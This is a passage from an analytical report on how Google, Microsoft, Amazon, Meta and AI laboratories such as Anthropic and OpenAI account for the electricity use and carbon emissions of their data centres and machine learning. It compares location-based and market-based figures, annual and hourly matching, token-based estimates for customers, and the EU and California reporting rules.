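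Those two rates are hard to reconcile. They imply that the data centres used 31.0 TWh of electricity in 2024 and the whole company used 31.4 TWh, which leaves 0.4 TWh for offices and other buildings. Those buildings used 1.2 TWh in 2025, and their use is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so the 39% is probably slightly too high.

The two Scope 2 figures, 15.1 million tonnes location-based and 2.8 million market-based, describe the same electricity. The gap comes from Google's contracts for clean power, mostly long-term agreements, and is very uneven across the world:

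| Region | Electricity | Renewable power allocated to it | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.2 TWh | 90% | 11.67 million t | 0.78 million t |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6.3 TWh | 95% | 1.10 million t | 0.13 million t |
| Latin America | 0.6 TWh | 82% | 0.13 million t | 0.01 million t |
| Asia Pacific | 4.5 TWh | 15% | 2.25 million t | 1.88 million t |
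| World | 43.6 TWh | 83% | 15.15 million t | 2.82 million t |

Asia Pacific used a tenth of the electricity but caused two thirds of the market-based emissions, because Google can buy little clean power there.

The 83% is also compatible with Google's statement that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy, because the two percentages are calculated differently. For the 100%, Google adds up renewable electricity from anywhere in the world, including surplus purchases in regions where it is plentiful. The total consists of 33.0 TWh from contracts and 10.6 TWh of renewable power that was already in the local grids, so almost a quarter of the match required no purchase of clean power.

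Where Google rents data-centre space, its Scope 2 figures include the power for its own servers but not for cooling, lighting and other overheads, which it counts under Scope 3. Those overheads caused 555,000 tonnes of emissions. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that would be about 1.4 TWh of electricity, presumably on top of the 43.6 TWh.

Google reports 15.9 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions for 2025 under the GHG Protocol's rules, but it measures progress towards its climate target with an "ambition-based" footprint, which has a lower Scope 3 figure. Brandt writes that clean energy and efficiency avoided 58 million tonnes, and that this footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. That implies a footprint of about 14.5 million tonnes. Subtracting 2.9 million for Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 leaves about 11.6 million for Scope 3.

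The 4.3 million tonnes are missing because Google excludes some categories of supply-chain emissions from its target and subtracts purchases of environmental certificates that the GHG Protocol doesn't yet recognise. The Verge reported in 2025 that the exclusions covered certain purchased goods and services and the company's food programmes, which Google considered peripheral or outside its control. A company can reasonably set a target for the emissions it can influence, but the choice affects the headline growth rate. Google's ambition-based footprint grew by 18% in 2025, while its full total grew by 24%, from the 15.2 million tonnes that The Verge found in an appendix for 2024 to 18.8 million. The 24% figure assumes that Google hasn't since revised its 2024 total.

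Using the location-based figure for electricity would raise the 2025 total to 31.2 million tonnes. A reader can therefore find 14.5, 18.8 or 31.2 million tonnes for the same company in the same year.

### What the accountants checked

Ernst & Young gave Google's schedules *limited assurance*, the level that a review provides. The firm mainly compared figures, questioned the staff responsible and studied the systems that collect the data. It reported that it was "not aware of any material modifications" that the schedules needed. An examination involves much more testing and gives *reasonable assurance*, a positive opinion that the figures follow the stated criteria.

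A review makes a large arithmetic error less likely, but it doesn't show that Google chose the best criteria. The reviewing firm warns that different acceptable methods can give materially different results. The firm gave no conclusion on the rest of Google's environmental report, and the schedules it reviewed do not include the climate targets or progress towards them.

Deloitte carried out a similar review for Microsoft, but only for the latest financial year. Microsoft has adjusted several of its earlier figures for new methods and for its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, so its reported growth since 2020 depends partly on figures Deloitte did not review.

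### The carbon in new hardware

Emissions from making servers and constructing buildings have grown quickly at all three large cloud providers. Companies report most of these emissions under *capital goods*, the Scope 3 category for equipment and buildings they expect to use for years.

| | Earlier year | Previous year | Latest year | Rise in latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.4 million t (2020) | 6.3 million t | 9.0 million t | 44% |
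| Amazon | 10.4 million t (2022) | 11.8 million t | 17.0 million t | 43% |
| Google, with use of sold products | | | 9.0 million t | |

Capital goods now account for 43% of Microsoft's total emissions, more than all its electricity by the market-based method. They account for nearly half of the increase in Amazon's emissions in 2025, although the category also includes warehouses. Google, citing business confidentiality, reports emissions from capital goods and from the electricity that customers' devices use as one figure, but says that the electricity part is not material. Brandt reports that Google's supply-chain emissions grew by 25%, which she attributes to new AI infrastructure and to suppliers in Asia whose grids have little carbon-free power.

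These increases include emissions from ordinary servers, offices and data-centre buildings, so they don't measure the emissions from AI hardware alone. The yearly figure also rises and falls with purchases, so a company that stopped expanding would report a steep fall even if it used its existing machines as much as before.

The estimates also depend partly on prices. Google calculates the emissions of its most important server components from models of their manufacture. For parts without such a model, it counts a share of the supplier's emissions proportional to what it pays the supplier. Microsoft uses similar methods. If a chip maker's AI cards cause half of its emissions but bring in 90% of its revenue, a company that bought all the cards would have to report 90% of the chip maker's emissions under the spending-based method. Rising chip prices can therefore raise reported emissions even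 if the company buys no more chips.

Microsoft calculates 78% of its capital-goods emissions with data from suppliers, while Google uses data from its suppliers and other partners for about 7%. The companies may define supplier data differently, since Google's models also draw on information about suppliers' manufacturing.

### Bounds on machine learning's share

Google's total electricity use can't show how much went to machine learning, but it limits the possible amount. Only Google has published a figure from which to start the calculation. In 2021 the company used 18.3 TWh, of which machine learning took 10 to 15%, or 1.8 to 2.7 TWh.

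If machine learning's share of the company's energy use stayed at 15%, it used 6.5 TWh in 2025. If machine learning instead accounted for all of the company's 25.3 TWh of growth since 2021, it used 27 to 28 TWh in 2025, including what it already used in 2021.

The table adds a case between the two, in which Google's electricity use outside machine learning grew 10% a year. The last column uses Google's location-based average of 348 grams per kilowatt-hour, though machine learning may run at sites that are cleaner or dirtier than average.

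| Assumption | Machine learning in 2025 | Share of Google's electricity | Location-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share stayed at 15% | 6.5 TWh | 15% | 2.3 million t |
| Other work grew by 10% a year | 20 to 21 TWh | 45 to 48% | 6.8 to 7.2 million t |
| All growth was machine learning | 27 to 28 TWh | 62 to 64% | 9.4 to 9.8 million t |

None of these figures is a measurement. The 15% share comes from single weeks in April, the last of them more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It would still hold only if the electricity for all of Google's other work had grown by 24% a year. That is conceivable, because the company's electricity use grew by about 22% a year between 2019 and 2021 while machine learning's share held steady. But growth has since sped up. If the rates of 27% and 37% both describe data centres, Google added about 18 of the 25 TWh in 2024 and 2025, when it was building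 infrastructure for AI.

The upper figure of 28 TWh isn't a strict limit either, because it assumes that Google's other work used as much electricity in 2025 as in 2021. Video, storage and ordinary cloud computing probably grew, which would make machine learning's true use lower. But if Google made that work more efficient, or replaced some of it with machine learning, that work's electricity use could have fallen, and machine learning could have used more than 28 TWh.

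The middle case seems the most plausible of the three, but the 10% is a guess. Nobody outside Google can narrow the range much, but Google could do so by repeating its 2022 measurement. A yearly figure from the same meters would make the assumptions unnecessary.

### The 2022 forecast against this record

Patterson and colleagues expected training emissions to level off and then shrink before 2030 if everyone in the field adopted their four practices. Google follows all four, but its electricity use still grew 2.4 times between 2021 and 2025. This growth refutes a looser reading of their paper, that such improvements would keep a large company's energy use roughly steady.

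The totals combine training with serving and everything else, so they can't be used to test the forecast, but they can show what it would require. Training used 4 to 6% of Google's electricity in 2021, or at most 1.1 TWh. If it used no more than that in 2025, its share must have fallen to 2.5% or less. Even if machine learning as a whole stayed at 15% of Google's electricity and training still took two fifths of that, training would have used 2.6 TWh in 2025, more than twice the 2021 maximum. If all the growth in electricity use came from machine learning, two fifths would be about 11 TWh.

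A fall to 2.5% is hard to believe at a company that develops its own leading models. SemiAnalysis estimates that roughly 40% of computing capacity at Google DeepMind goes to training, which also strongly suggests otherwise.

Grids haven't become cleaner nearly fast enough to offset the growth in energy use. Microsoft's location-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by 19% in five years, while its electricity use rose by 244%. Google's location-based emissions were 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 348 in 2025. Its training emissions are therefore very unlikely to have begun to plateau by the location-based method.

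Someone who accepts market-based accounting could still argue that training emissions fell. Google's total Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 2% in 2025, though training caused only part of those emissions. The original paper doesn't settle which accounting method to use, since it mixed market-based and location-based figures when comparing GLaM with GPT-3.

The forecast also covers the whole field and runs to 2030, so a later fall is still possible. It does not cover manufacturing, where reported growth has been among the fastest.

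### Annual matching and its critics

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each report 100% renewable electricity, yet each still has between 2.7 and 3.7 million tonnes of market-based emissions. They calculate the percentage over a whole year and count renewable power already in the grid. According to Amazon's *2025 Renewable Energy Assurance* (2026), the company adds the output of projects it has enabled to the renewable share of its local grids, then divides the sum by its total consumption. Its cloud business tries to buy renewable electricity on the grids where it operates, but Amazon says it may buy certificates from elsewhere if this isn't feasible.

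Microsoft's recent accounts show how much certificates can matter. In February 2025, the company stopped buying "spot" certificates, which it bought separately from the power under short-term agreements with existing projects. It had concluded that long-term contracts did more for its climate goals.

| Microsoft | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 29.8 TWh | 37.0 TWh | up 24% |
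| Scope 2, location-based | 10.0 million t | 12.0 million t | up 21% |
| Scope 2, market-based | 0.26 million t | 2.71 million t | about 10 times |
| Total, with market-based Scope 2 | 16.7 million t | 21.1 million t | up 27% |

Microsoft's total would have risen by 12% instead of 27% if it had bought enough certificates to keep its market-based Scope 2 emissions at 0.26 million tonnes. ESG Dive (2026) reports that Microsoft named data-centre expansion and the end of these "non-additional" certificates as causes of the increase. A certificate is non-additional if the wind or solar farm would have produced the same power without the buyer's money.

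Microsoft deserves some credit for a change that made its own figures look worse. Because of that change, its market-based emissions from before February 2025 can't be compared with those from after, but its location-based emissions still can.

Supporters of annual matching can point to the clean energy that companies have paid for under it. Brandt writes that Google signed agreements for nearly 35 gigawatts of new clean energy between 2010 and 2025. Amazon has invested in 712 projects with a capacity of 42 gigawatts, some of which are still under construction. A company gets almost no credit for this in a location-based account. Dividing location-based emissions by electricity use gives 324 grams per kilowatt-hour for Meta, 325 for Microsoft and 348 for Google, so companies with very different contracts get similar figures. Annual matching also lets a company in a region with little clean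 power pay for a solar farm in a place where one can be built.

Critics want the location-based figure because it reflects the electricity that the machines draw from the grid. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 and its average grid intensity hardly changed, so its location-based emissions must have grown by more than a third. Google's announcement emphasised a 2% fall in operational emissions, calculated with the market-based method. Both statements are correct, but the 2% fall doesn't show how much extra power a grid needs for AI.

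The Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group critical of Google's reporting, says in Computer Weekly that the company's Scope 2 emissions have risen 820% since 2010, apparently counted by the location-based method. Google rejects the group's analysis. The figure reflects 15 years of growth across the whole company, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI.

Another weakness of market-based figures is that two companies may count the same clean power. The residual mix is supposed to prevent this, but reliable residual figures exist only for Europe. Ernst & Young acknowledges in its report that Google's method may lead to double counting elsewhere. Microsoft also uses ordinary grid averages outside Europe.

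The market-based figure still has some meaning. S&P Global (2026) reads Amazon's 34% rise as a sign that the company relies partly on conventional power stations to expand. But a company with enough certificates would not have reported that rise, even if its machines had drawn the same power.

### Matching every hour

Hourly matching is meant to make the market-based method follow the grid more closely. It lets a company count clean power only against electricity it uses in the same hour. The company proves this with *granular certificates*, which show when a plant generated the power. Ordinary certificates don't have to show the hour.

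Suppose the invented company from the first section buys certificates from a solar farm for all 8,100 MWh it uses in a year. Its machines draw the same power day and night. For simplicity, assume the solar farm produces steadily for 12 hours a day and nothing for the other 12. By day it produces twice as much as the company uses, so half of its output is surplus.

| Method | Electricity matched | Emissions |
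|---|---|---|
| Location-based | | 2,836 t |
| Market-based, annual matching | 100% | 0 t |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 50% | 1,418 t |

The company could improve its hourly result with batteries, wind power or a plant that runs at night, but not by buying more solar certificates. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026), granular certificates are meant to encourage energy storage and steady sources such as geothermal and nuclear power.

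Whether the zero is misleading depends on what happens to the surplus. If the extra solar power at noon lets a gas plant reduce its output, it avoids emissions, which may be as large as those from the company's electricity at night. In that case, annual matching gives a roughly correct figure for the company's net effect on emissions. If the grid already has more solar power than it can use at noon, the surplus only displaces other solar power and avoids no emissions. Hourly matching overstates the company's net emissions when the surplus replaces gas, because it gives the company no credit for that surplus.

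The second situation becomes more common as more solar farms open, which strengthens the case for hourly matching. So does data centres' heavy use of power at night. But hourly matching is harder to carry out, because a company needs hourly records for its consumption and for every plant it buys from, and granular certificates are still scarce. Brandt told Trellis that the market would need time to grow.

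Hourly accounts could be especially useful for machine learning. A company could report lower emissions for experiments it ran when the sun was shining than for prompts it answered at night. Annual matching gives it no reason to move any work, because both already count as zero.

### The revision of the rules

The GHG Protocol has proposed hourly matching as part of its revision of the Scope 2 rules. In July 2026 the standards board asked for further work, so the 2015 guidance, which allows annual certificates, remains in force.

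The four companies' current practices show how far each would have to change under the new rules, but they are only indirect evidence of what the companies want from those rules.

Google is closest to the proposal. It began using granular certificates in 2025, some from its own long-term agreements and some from the market. Since 2020, it has aimed to run on carbon-free energy every hour in every region by 2030. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) describes this goal as one of Google's "moonshots". Google is not near the goal in Asia Pacific, and Axios reports that Google's share of carbon-free electricity stayed roughly flat in 2025. Google also still advertises its 100% annual match.

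Microsoft no longer buys spot certificates but still matches its electricity over a year. It says it buys renewable power in the markets where it operates, as the current rules ask, but its accounts suggest that it doesn't always manage to. The company matched 34.5 of its 37.0 TWh, leaving 2.5 TWh. If that remainder had caused all 2.7 million tonnes of its market-based emissions, each kilowatt-hour would have emitted about 1,090 grams, far more than the 695 grams of India's coal-heavy grid. Some of the matched power therefore presumably came from regions where Microsoft had more than it needed, and did not lower its emissions in Asia, where three quarters of them arose.

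Amazon uses annual accounting and has reported a 100% match for three years in a row. GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* reports that a group of Amazon employees accuses the company of pressing the GHG Protocol and another standards body, the Science Based Targets initiative, to adopt weaker rules. Amazon's published method does not confirm the accusation, since it shows only that the company counts by the year.

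In its *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025), Meta also promises to match all its electricity with clean and renewable energy. Some investors doubt that its contracts can keep up with its data centres. In a proposal published by the investor network PRI, *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, they ask how the company will reconcile AI's energy demand with its climate commitments. In November 2026, Barrett (2026) reported in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* that Meta was reconsidering one of its main climate promises.

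Meta's reported emissions could change more than any other company's under an hourly rule. Its market-based emissions for 2024 were 1,358 tonnes for 18.4 TWh of electricity, or less than a tenth of a gram per kilowatt-hour. If clean power matched 70% of its use hour by hour and the rest came from average local grids, the figure would be about 1.8 million tonnes for the same electricity use.

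## Rented computing, undisclosed totals and the rules on reporting

The four large technology companies publish yearly emissions for the machines they run. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing from such companies, and by late 2026 neither was known to have published a total of its own. Much of the electricity used for their models is therefore counted in the reports of the companies that own the machines, combined with everyone else's use.

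### One batch of electricity in several reports

Suppose a data-centre owner buys 10,000 MWh of electricity in a year for servers it runs for an AI laboratory. Generating that electricity emits 3,500 tonnes at the American average of 0.35 tonnes per MWh. The laboratory sells access to its model, and a bank buys 2% of the answers.

| Company | Where the emissions appear | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | Scope 1 | 3,500 t |
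| Data-centre owner | Scope 2, purchased electricity | 3,500 t |
| AI laboratory | Scope 3, purchased services | 3,500 t |
| Bank | Scope 3, purchased services | 70 t |
| The laboratory's other customers | Scope 3, purchased services | 3,430 t |

The entries add up to 14,000 tonnes, although only 3,500 were emitted. This repetition is deliberate under the GHG Protocol. Llopis-Garcia points out that a supplier's Scope 1 and 2 emissions are supposed to reappear in its customers' Scope 3. Each company can reduce the same emissions, the owner by choosing a cleaner grid, the laboratory by choosing a more efficient model, and the bank by using a smaller model or fewer prompts.

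Electricity that appears in more than one company's report is double counted when someone adds the reports together to get an industry total. A company can also double count within its own report by entering the same electricity twice. For example, a customer might reserve some accelerators for the year and pay per token for extra work. It should count the reserved machines by the hour and only the extra work by the token, because also counting the tokens its reserved machines produced would count that work twice.

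The scope can also depend on who runs the servers and who owns the building. A laboratory that operates its own servers in a rented building can report their electricity under Scope 2, as Google does in the space it leases. If the owner burns gas on the site, those emissions fall under the owner's Scope 1. If landlord and tenant each decide that the electricity belongs to the other, both put it in Scope 3, and a sum of all companies' Scope 2 emissions leaves out the resulting emissions.

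None of this affects a laboratory's fleet total, which should include every machine that does its work, whoever owns it. But anyone who adds Anthropic's total to Amazon's has to subtract the machines Anthropic rents from Amazon.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

Before California's reporting deadline of 10 November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported in August that neither company had made a net-zero pledge, although Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal. OpenAI has given a figure per query and supplied data for the GPT-3 estimate. But Anthropic has never disclosed any energy or emissions data, according to *State of AI Climate Impact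 2026* (Joshi, 2026), a briefing by a climate writer who is highly critical of the industry.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to SpaceX. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, it hardly mentioned the environment in its filing. It added water scarcity as a business risk but did not address emissions, and it didn't answer Raimonde and Maxwell's request for comment. Its Colossus data centres near Memphis run on gas turbines, some of which lacked air permits in August. Anthropic rents computing there for $1.25 billion a month, according to Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026).

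The other two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, did reply to Raimonde and Maxwell, but neither gave a figure. Anthropic said it was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm, to measure its company-wide footprint and comply with California's law. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners before the deadline. It also mentioned a sustainability steering committee and its promises to use little water and protect ecosystems around its Stargate data centres. Both companies were hiring staff for environmental reporting.

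Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, writes that the company plans to move towards dedicated data centres and is relying on gas to power them, but says little about what this means for the climate. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic's filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*, reports that the filing also covered financial risks from fossil fuels, which by Joshi's reading include volatile gas prices and competition with other buyers of gas. Investors therefore learned that gas might become expensive, but not how much carbon dioxide would come from burning Anthropic's share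 of it.

Most American investors have stopped pressing for such figures. Funds with environmental or social themes took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, told Raimonde and Maxwell that a company has little incentive to discuss a climate risk if no law requires it and no shareholder asks. Still, about a quarter of the large technology companies' shareholders have recently voted for better climate disclosure, and the investment firm Trillium was reviewing OpenAI and Anthropic.

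### An outside forecast for Anthropic

Three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) projected that the company's electricity emissions would be 32 million tonnes in 2028, with a range of 17 to 38 million. The 32 million tonnes would be about twice Google's location-based electricity emissions in 2025.

The estimate starts from contracts under which Anthropic had agreed, as of October 2026, to use 15 gigawatts of computing. The group could link 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of this to particular sites. Gas generators at those sites would supply about 2.5 gigawatts of the power, and the grid would supply the rest. Most of the generators are simple turbines and engines that emit more per kilowatt-hour than a modern gas power station. The group expects gas to generate about 87% of all the electricity and coal 11%, with average emissions of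 1,033 to 1,076 pounds of CO2e per megawatt-hour, or roughly 480 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Dividing the emissions by this carbon intensity shows how much electricity the forecast assumes:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2028 | 17 million t | 32 million t | 38 million t |
| Electricity at 480 g/kWh | 35 TWh | 67 TWh | 79 TWh |
| Average power over the year | 4.0 GW | 7.6 GW | 9.0 GW |

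The middle case implies that the sites draw 79% of 9.6 gigawatts on average, which is plausible for busy data centres. The high case implies 94%, leaving hardly any room for quiet hours or repairs. The group attributes its range to uncertainty about average power use, including cooling and how busy the machines will be.

These amounts are all forecasts. In the middle case, Anthropic would use about 1.6 times as much electricity as all of Google's data centres did in 2025. The forecast could be too high because, although the contracts exist, some of the buildings may be late or the chips idle in 2028. It could also be too low because it leaves out emissions from making the hardware and at least 5 gigawatts of contracted computing that the group could not place.

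The group's result is also higher because it assigns Anthropic no wind or solar power from the grid, on the grounds that a grid operator typically meets new demand by generating more power from gas and coal. This is reasonable for estimating the effect of adding a data centre, but a location-based corporate report uses the grid's average, which includes wind and solar. If the grid electricity in the middle case had the American average intensity, and the on-site gas stayed at 480 grams, the total would be about 25 million tonnes.

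In its most striking comparison, the group says that Anthropic's emissions could exceed the combined location-based Scope 2 emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which come to about 33 million tonnes. The group's middle case falls just short of that total. The group also compares a forecast for 2028 with reports for 2024 and 2025, and if Anthropic rents machines from one of the three companies, the electricity those machines use could be counted on both sides.

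Joshi's briefing puts emissions from Anthropic's upcoming projects at nearly 20 million tonnes a year, close to the group's low case. It also gives about 6 million tonnes a year for the 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators that Anthropic agreed to buy in November. At 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, the generators would have to run at about 80% of full output all year to emit that much. If Anthropic keeps some as spares, total emissions from the generators will be lower.

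These sources want to change how companies power data centres, and high estimates help their case. Better Data Center Project asks for donations and has published a critical report on gas-powered data centres. Climate Power is a campaign group. Its claim that Anthropic pollutes more than xAI is about air pollution, so it doesn't help estimate carbon. All three published within the two weeks before the shares began trading, when criticism would attract the most attention. Anthropic also had a reason not to publish a large number then. Better Data Center Project publishes its list of sites, so others can check the capacities, but only Anthropic and its landlords can replace the assumed power use with meter readings.

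### Calculating a customer's share from tokens

Customers face the same lack of data on a smaller scale. A bank that pays to use a model knows how many tokens it bought but not how much electricity they required. Llopis-Garcia's method converts token counts into emissions using four terms: electricity for serving, server manufacture, data-centre construction and the final training runs.

The method first adjusts for the kind of token, because writing a token takes more energy than reading one:

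effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × new input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

Cached input is text that the system has already processed. The divisor is there because the energy measurements behind the method already include the reading of some input. The emissions are then:

emissions = effective tokens × (electricity + servers + construction) + billed tokens × training

For a medium-sized model, the accelerators use 0.119 kWh per million effective tokens. Multiplying by 1.5 for the rest of the server, 1.1 for idle machines and a PUE of 1.2 gives 0.236 kWh. At a world average of 483 grams of CO2e per kWh, this produces 0.114 kg of CO2e.

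Suppose a firm pays for 100 million output tokens, 500 million new input tokens and 1,000 million cached input tokens in a year. These 1,600 million billed tokens amount to 224 million effective tokens.

| Term | Medium-sized model | Largest class of model |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 25.5 kg | 95.0 kg |
| Making the servers | 0.7 kg | 2.9 kg |
| Building the data centre | 0.3 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Final training runs | 4.7 kg | 20.5 kg |
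| Total | 31 kg | 120 kg |

Multiplying the billed tokens by the serving figure, an easy mistake, would give 190 kg for the medium-sized model.

The training term is less reliable than the others. It divides the emissions that Meta reported for training its Llama 3.1 models by 695 trillion tokens, an estimate of what a model serves in a year. That estimate is based on another company's model, an OpenAI coding model that, according to OpenAI, served over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks.

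In the paper's examples, a firm of 200 people causes 8.5 kg of emissions a year, while fifty developers using coding agents cause 2.1 tonnes with a medium-sized model or 8.3 tonnes with one from the largest class. Even with the medium-sized model, each developer causes about a thousand times as much as each person at the firm. With the largest class, each developer causes 166 kg. This roughly agrees with Bahi's value of 2,150 Wh for a developer's day with agents, which would give about 240 kg over 230 working days on the same average grid.

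Most companies that count this purchase at all multiply what they spent by the computer-services industry's average emissions per unit of spending. Llopis-Garcia calculates that this gives an estimate 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as the token method does. The paper uses a factor of 0.118 kg per euro at 2019 prices. If the firm in the example paid €15 per million output tokens, €3 per million new input tokens and €0.30 per million cached input tokens, its bill would be €3,300. Adjusting for inflation and applying the factor gives 317 kg, ten times the token result.

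The factor dates from before the AI boom and covers software development and consulting as well as data centres, so it is a poor guide to the electricity used per euro spent on tokens. If the supplier halved its prices, the firm's spending-based estimate would halve even though the machines had done the same work. If the firm moved the work to Amazon's region in Stockholm, where the grid is very clean, the token-based estimate would fall from 31 to about 8 kg, but the spending-based estimate would stay at 317 kg.

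The spending-based figure may not be ten times too high, because part of the tenfold gap comes from activities that the token method leaves out, such as the supplier's offices and staff. The token figure may also be too low. It uses the most efficient server settings that still produce at least 20 tokens a second for each user, and real services may not run so efficiently. Averaging all the tested settings that meet this speed raises the serving emissions of medium-sized models 2.9 times. The firm's total would then be 82 kg, and the gap would shrink to about fourfold.

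Llopis-Garcia also calculates the firm's total with all model development included, by replacing the training term with a multiple of the serving energy. The total rises from 31 kg to 42 kg with a multiple of 0.67, from Google's measurements for 2019 to 2021, to 61 kg with the central value of 1.5, and to 85 kg with 2.5, from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Llopis-Garcia reports these totals separately because the multiples describe companies or the industry rather than the model a customer uses.

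Nobody has tested the method against metered energy, as the paper acknowledges. Its energy data come from open models run on test machines, and customers of closed models have to assign each model to a size class, often by its price. SOMA AI, the Barcelona firm where Llopis-Garcia works, is in this field and could benefit if companies adopt the method. But the data and calculator are open, so others can test them.

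The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the energy a laboratory uses to serve its models. OpenAI's coding model handled about 1.9 trillion tokens a day. With the method's default mix of input and output, that would take 50 GWh a year if the model were medium-sized and 184 GWh if it were in the largest class. If a laboratory published its yearly tokens by model, outsiders could estimate its serving energy this way, but the estimate would not cover its experiments.

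### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this figure to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but don't have to share it with customers or the public. The Act doesn't specify whether the figure includes serving. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training and development, because it follows an item on training computation and companies are allowed to derive it from the computing they used. But the text refers only to the model's energy consumption, and the European Commission can still specify how to measure it. The amendments of July 2026 left this duty unchanged.

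Officials could add up the figures for one company's models, but the total would omit its ranking and recommendation models, which usually aren't general-purpose. If the figures cover only training and development, the total would also omit serving.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive covers whole companies. It now applies to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Where climate change is material to their business, they must publish their Scope 3 emissions for each significant category. Under revised standards for 2027 onwards, they would also show purchased cloud and data-centre services separately, where applicable. That figure would combine a customer's AI use with its file storage and ordinary software. Raimonde and Maxwell write that the directive would require OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose all their emissions by 2029, although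 the EU has already delayed and narrowed the rules once.

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. The reports cover each site as a whole, so they don't separate machine learning from other computing.

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, covers American companies, public or private, that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. That includes about 2,500 companies, among them the big AI companies, according to Marketplace. The state's regulation took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), and companies had to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 10 November. Scope 3 reporting was due to follow in 2027.

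The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court upheld the Scope 1 and 2 requirements for now and found the Scope 3 requirement probably unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated Scopes 1 and 2 as facts about a company's own operations that investors can use, much like a product warning. They applied a stricter free-speech test to Scope 3. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), they reasoned that other companies hold the data and estimates from industry averages aren't accurate enough to justify the burden. The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must now decide whether the law can stand without Scope 3, and if it can't, California may lose the whole law.

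The ruling could leave a large gap in what AI laboratories report. Raimonde and Maxwell had pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might classify rented computing as Scope 3 and so delay reporting most of their emissions until 2027. If the Scope 3 requirement is removed, they might never have to report those emissions in California. In this section's earlier example, the laboratory would report only the emissions from its offices and any machines it owns, and the 3,500 tonnes would appear in the data-centre owner's total.

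The court's reasoning about inaccurate data applies poorly to rented computing, because a laboratory that leases whole buildings for years can ask the owner for meter readings, which a company with thousands of small suppliers can't easily do. The gap in reporting may narrow without a change in the law. If Anthropic moves into data centres it controls, emissions from their grid electricity belong in its Scope 2, and emissions from gas generators it operates belong in its Scope 1.

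| Duty | Who sees the figures | Would it reveal a machine-learning total? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, energy of each model | Authorities only | No, and it may exclude serving |
| EU corporate reporting | Public | Nearly, for a laboratory; no, for Google or Microsoft |
| EU data-centre reporting | Authorities; the public sees less detail | No |
| California, Scopes 1 and 2 | Public | Only for machines that a laboratory counts as its own |
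| California, Scope 3 | Nobody, unless the requirement survives | Nearly, for a laboratory; no, for Google or Microsoft |

A complete company report would reveal much more about a laboratory than about Google, because nearly all of a laboratory's computing is machine learning.

### Should companies have to report AI separately?

Voluntary reporting has produced one percentage from Google, for 2019 to 2021, and a few per-prompt figures. Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that this isn't enough for the people who need the numbers. Sasha Luccioni of Sustainable AI Group told Raimonde and Maxwell that customers who want to choose AI services with the climate in mind are "just flying blind". Mary Nichols, who used to lead California's air regulator, wants to know how much grid capacity data centres use. There is also some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. The appeals court accepted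 studies in which compulsory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8%. Those studies covered company emissions in general, so requiring a separate figure for AI might have a smaller effect.

Companies can object that the figures would help their competitors. A laboratory's electricity use suggests how many chips it runs, and the split between development and serving suggests how much it is investing in its next models. This concern is fair for monthly or site-level data but less convincing for a yearly total published several months later. Anthropic has already told investors what it spends on computing, and a competitor can make a reasonable estimate of its electricity use from that figure. Google gave its percentage as a range for past years, and a regulator could accept ranges for the more sensitive split between development and serving.

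The cost of reporting depends on what the law requires. Google already measures its machines' power use every few minutes, and a data-centre owner needs meters to bill its tenants. Adding up the energy used by accelerators and their servers would therefore cost a large company little. Separating a small model's energy use from that of other software on a shared processor takes far more work, as Google's sampling of software libraries showed. A law could exempt small companies and let large ones estimate the energy used by models on shared processors, provided they explain their method.

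Making companies' figures comparable is harder. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is not yet a standard way to measure these emissions. Companies disagree about how to assign training to a model and how to spread the emissions from making a chip over its life. If a law required a single carbon figure now, one company might count only final training runs and market-based electricity while another counted everything.

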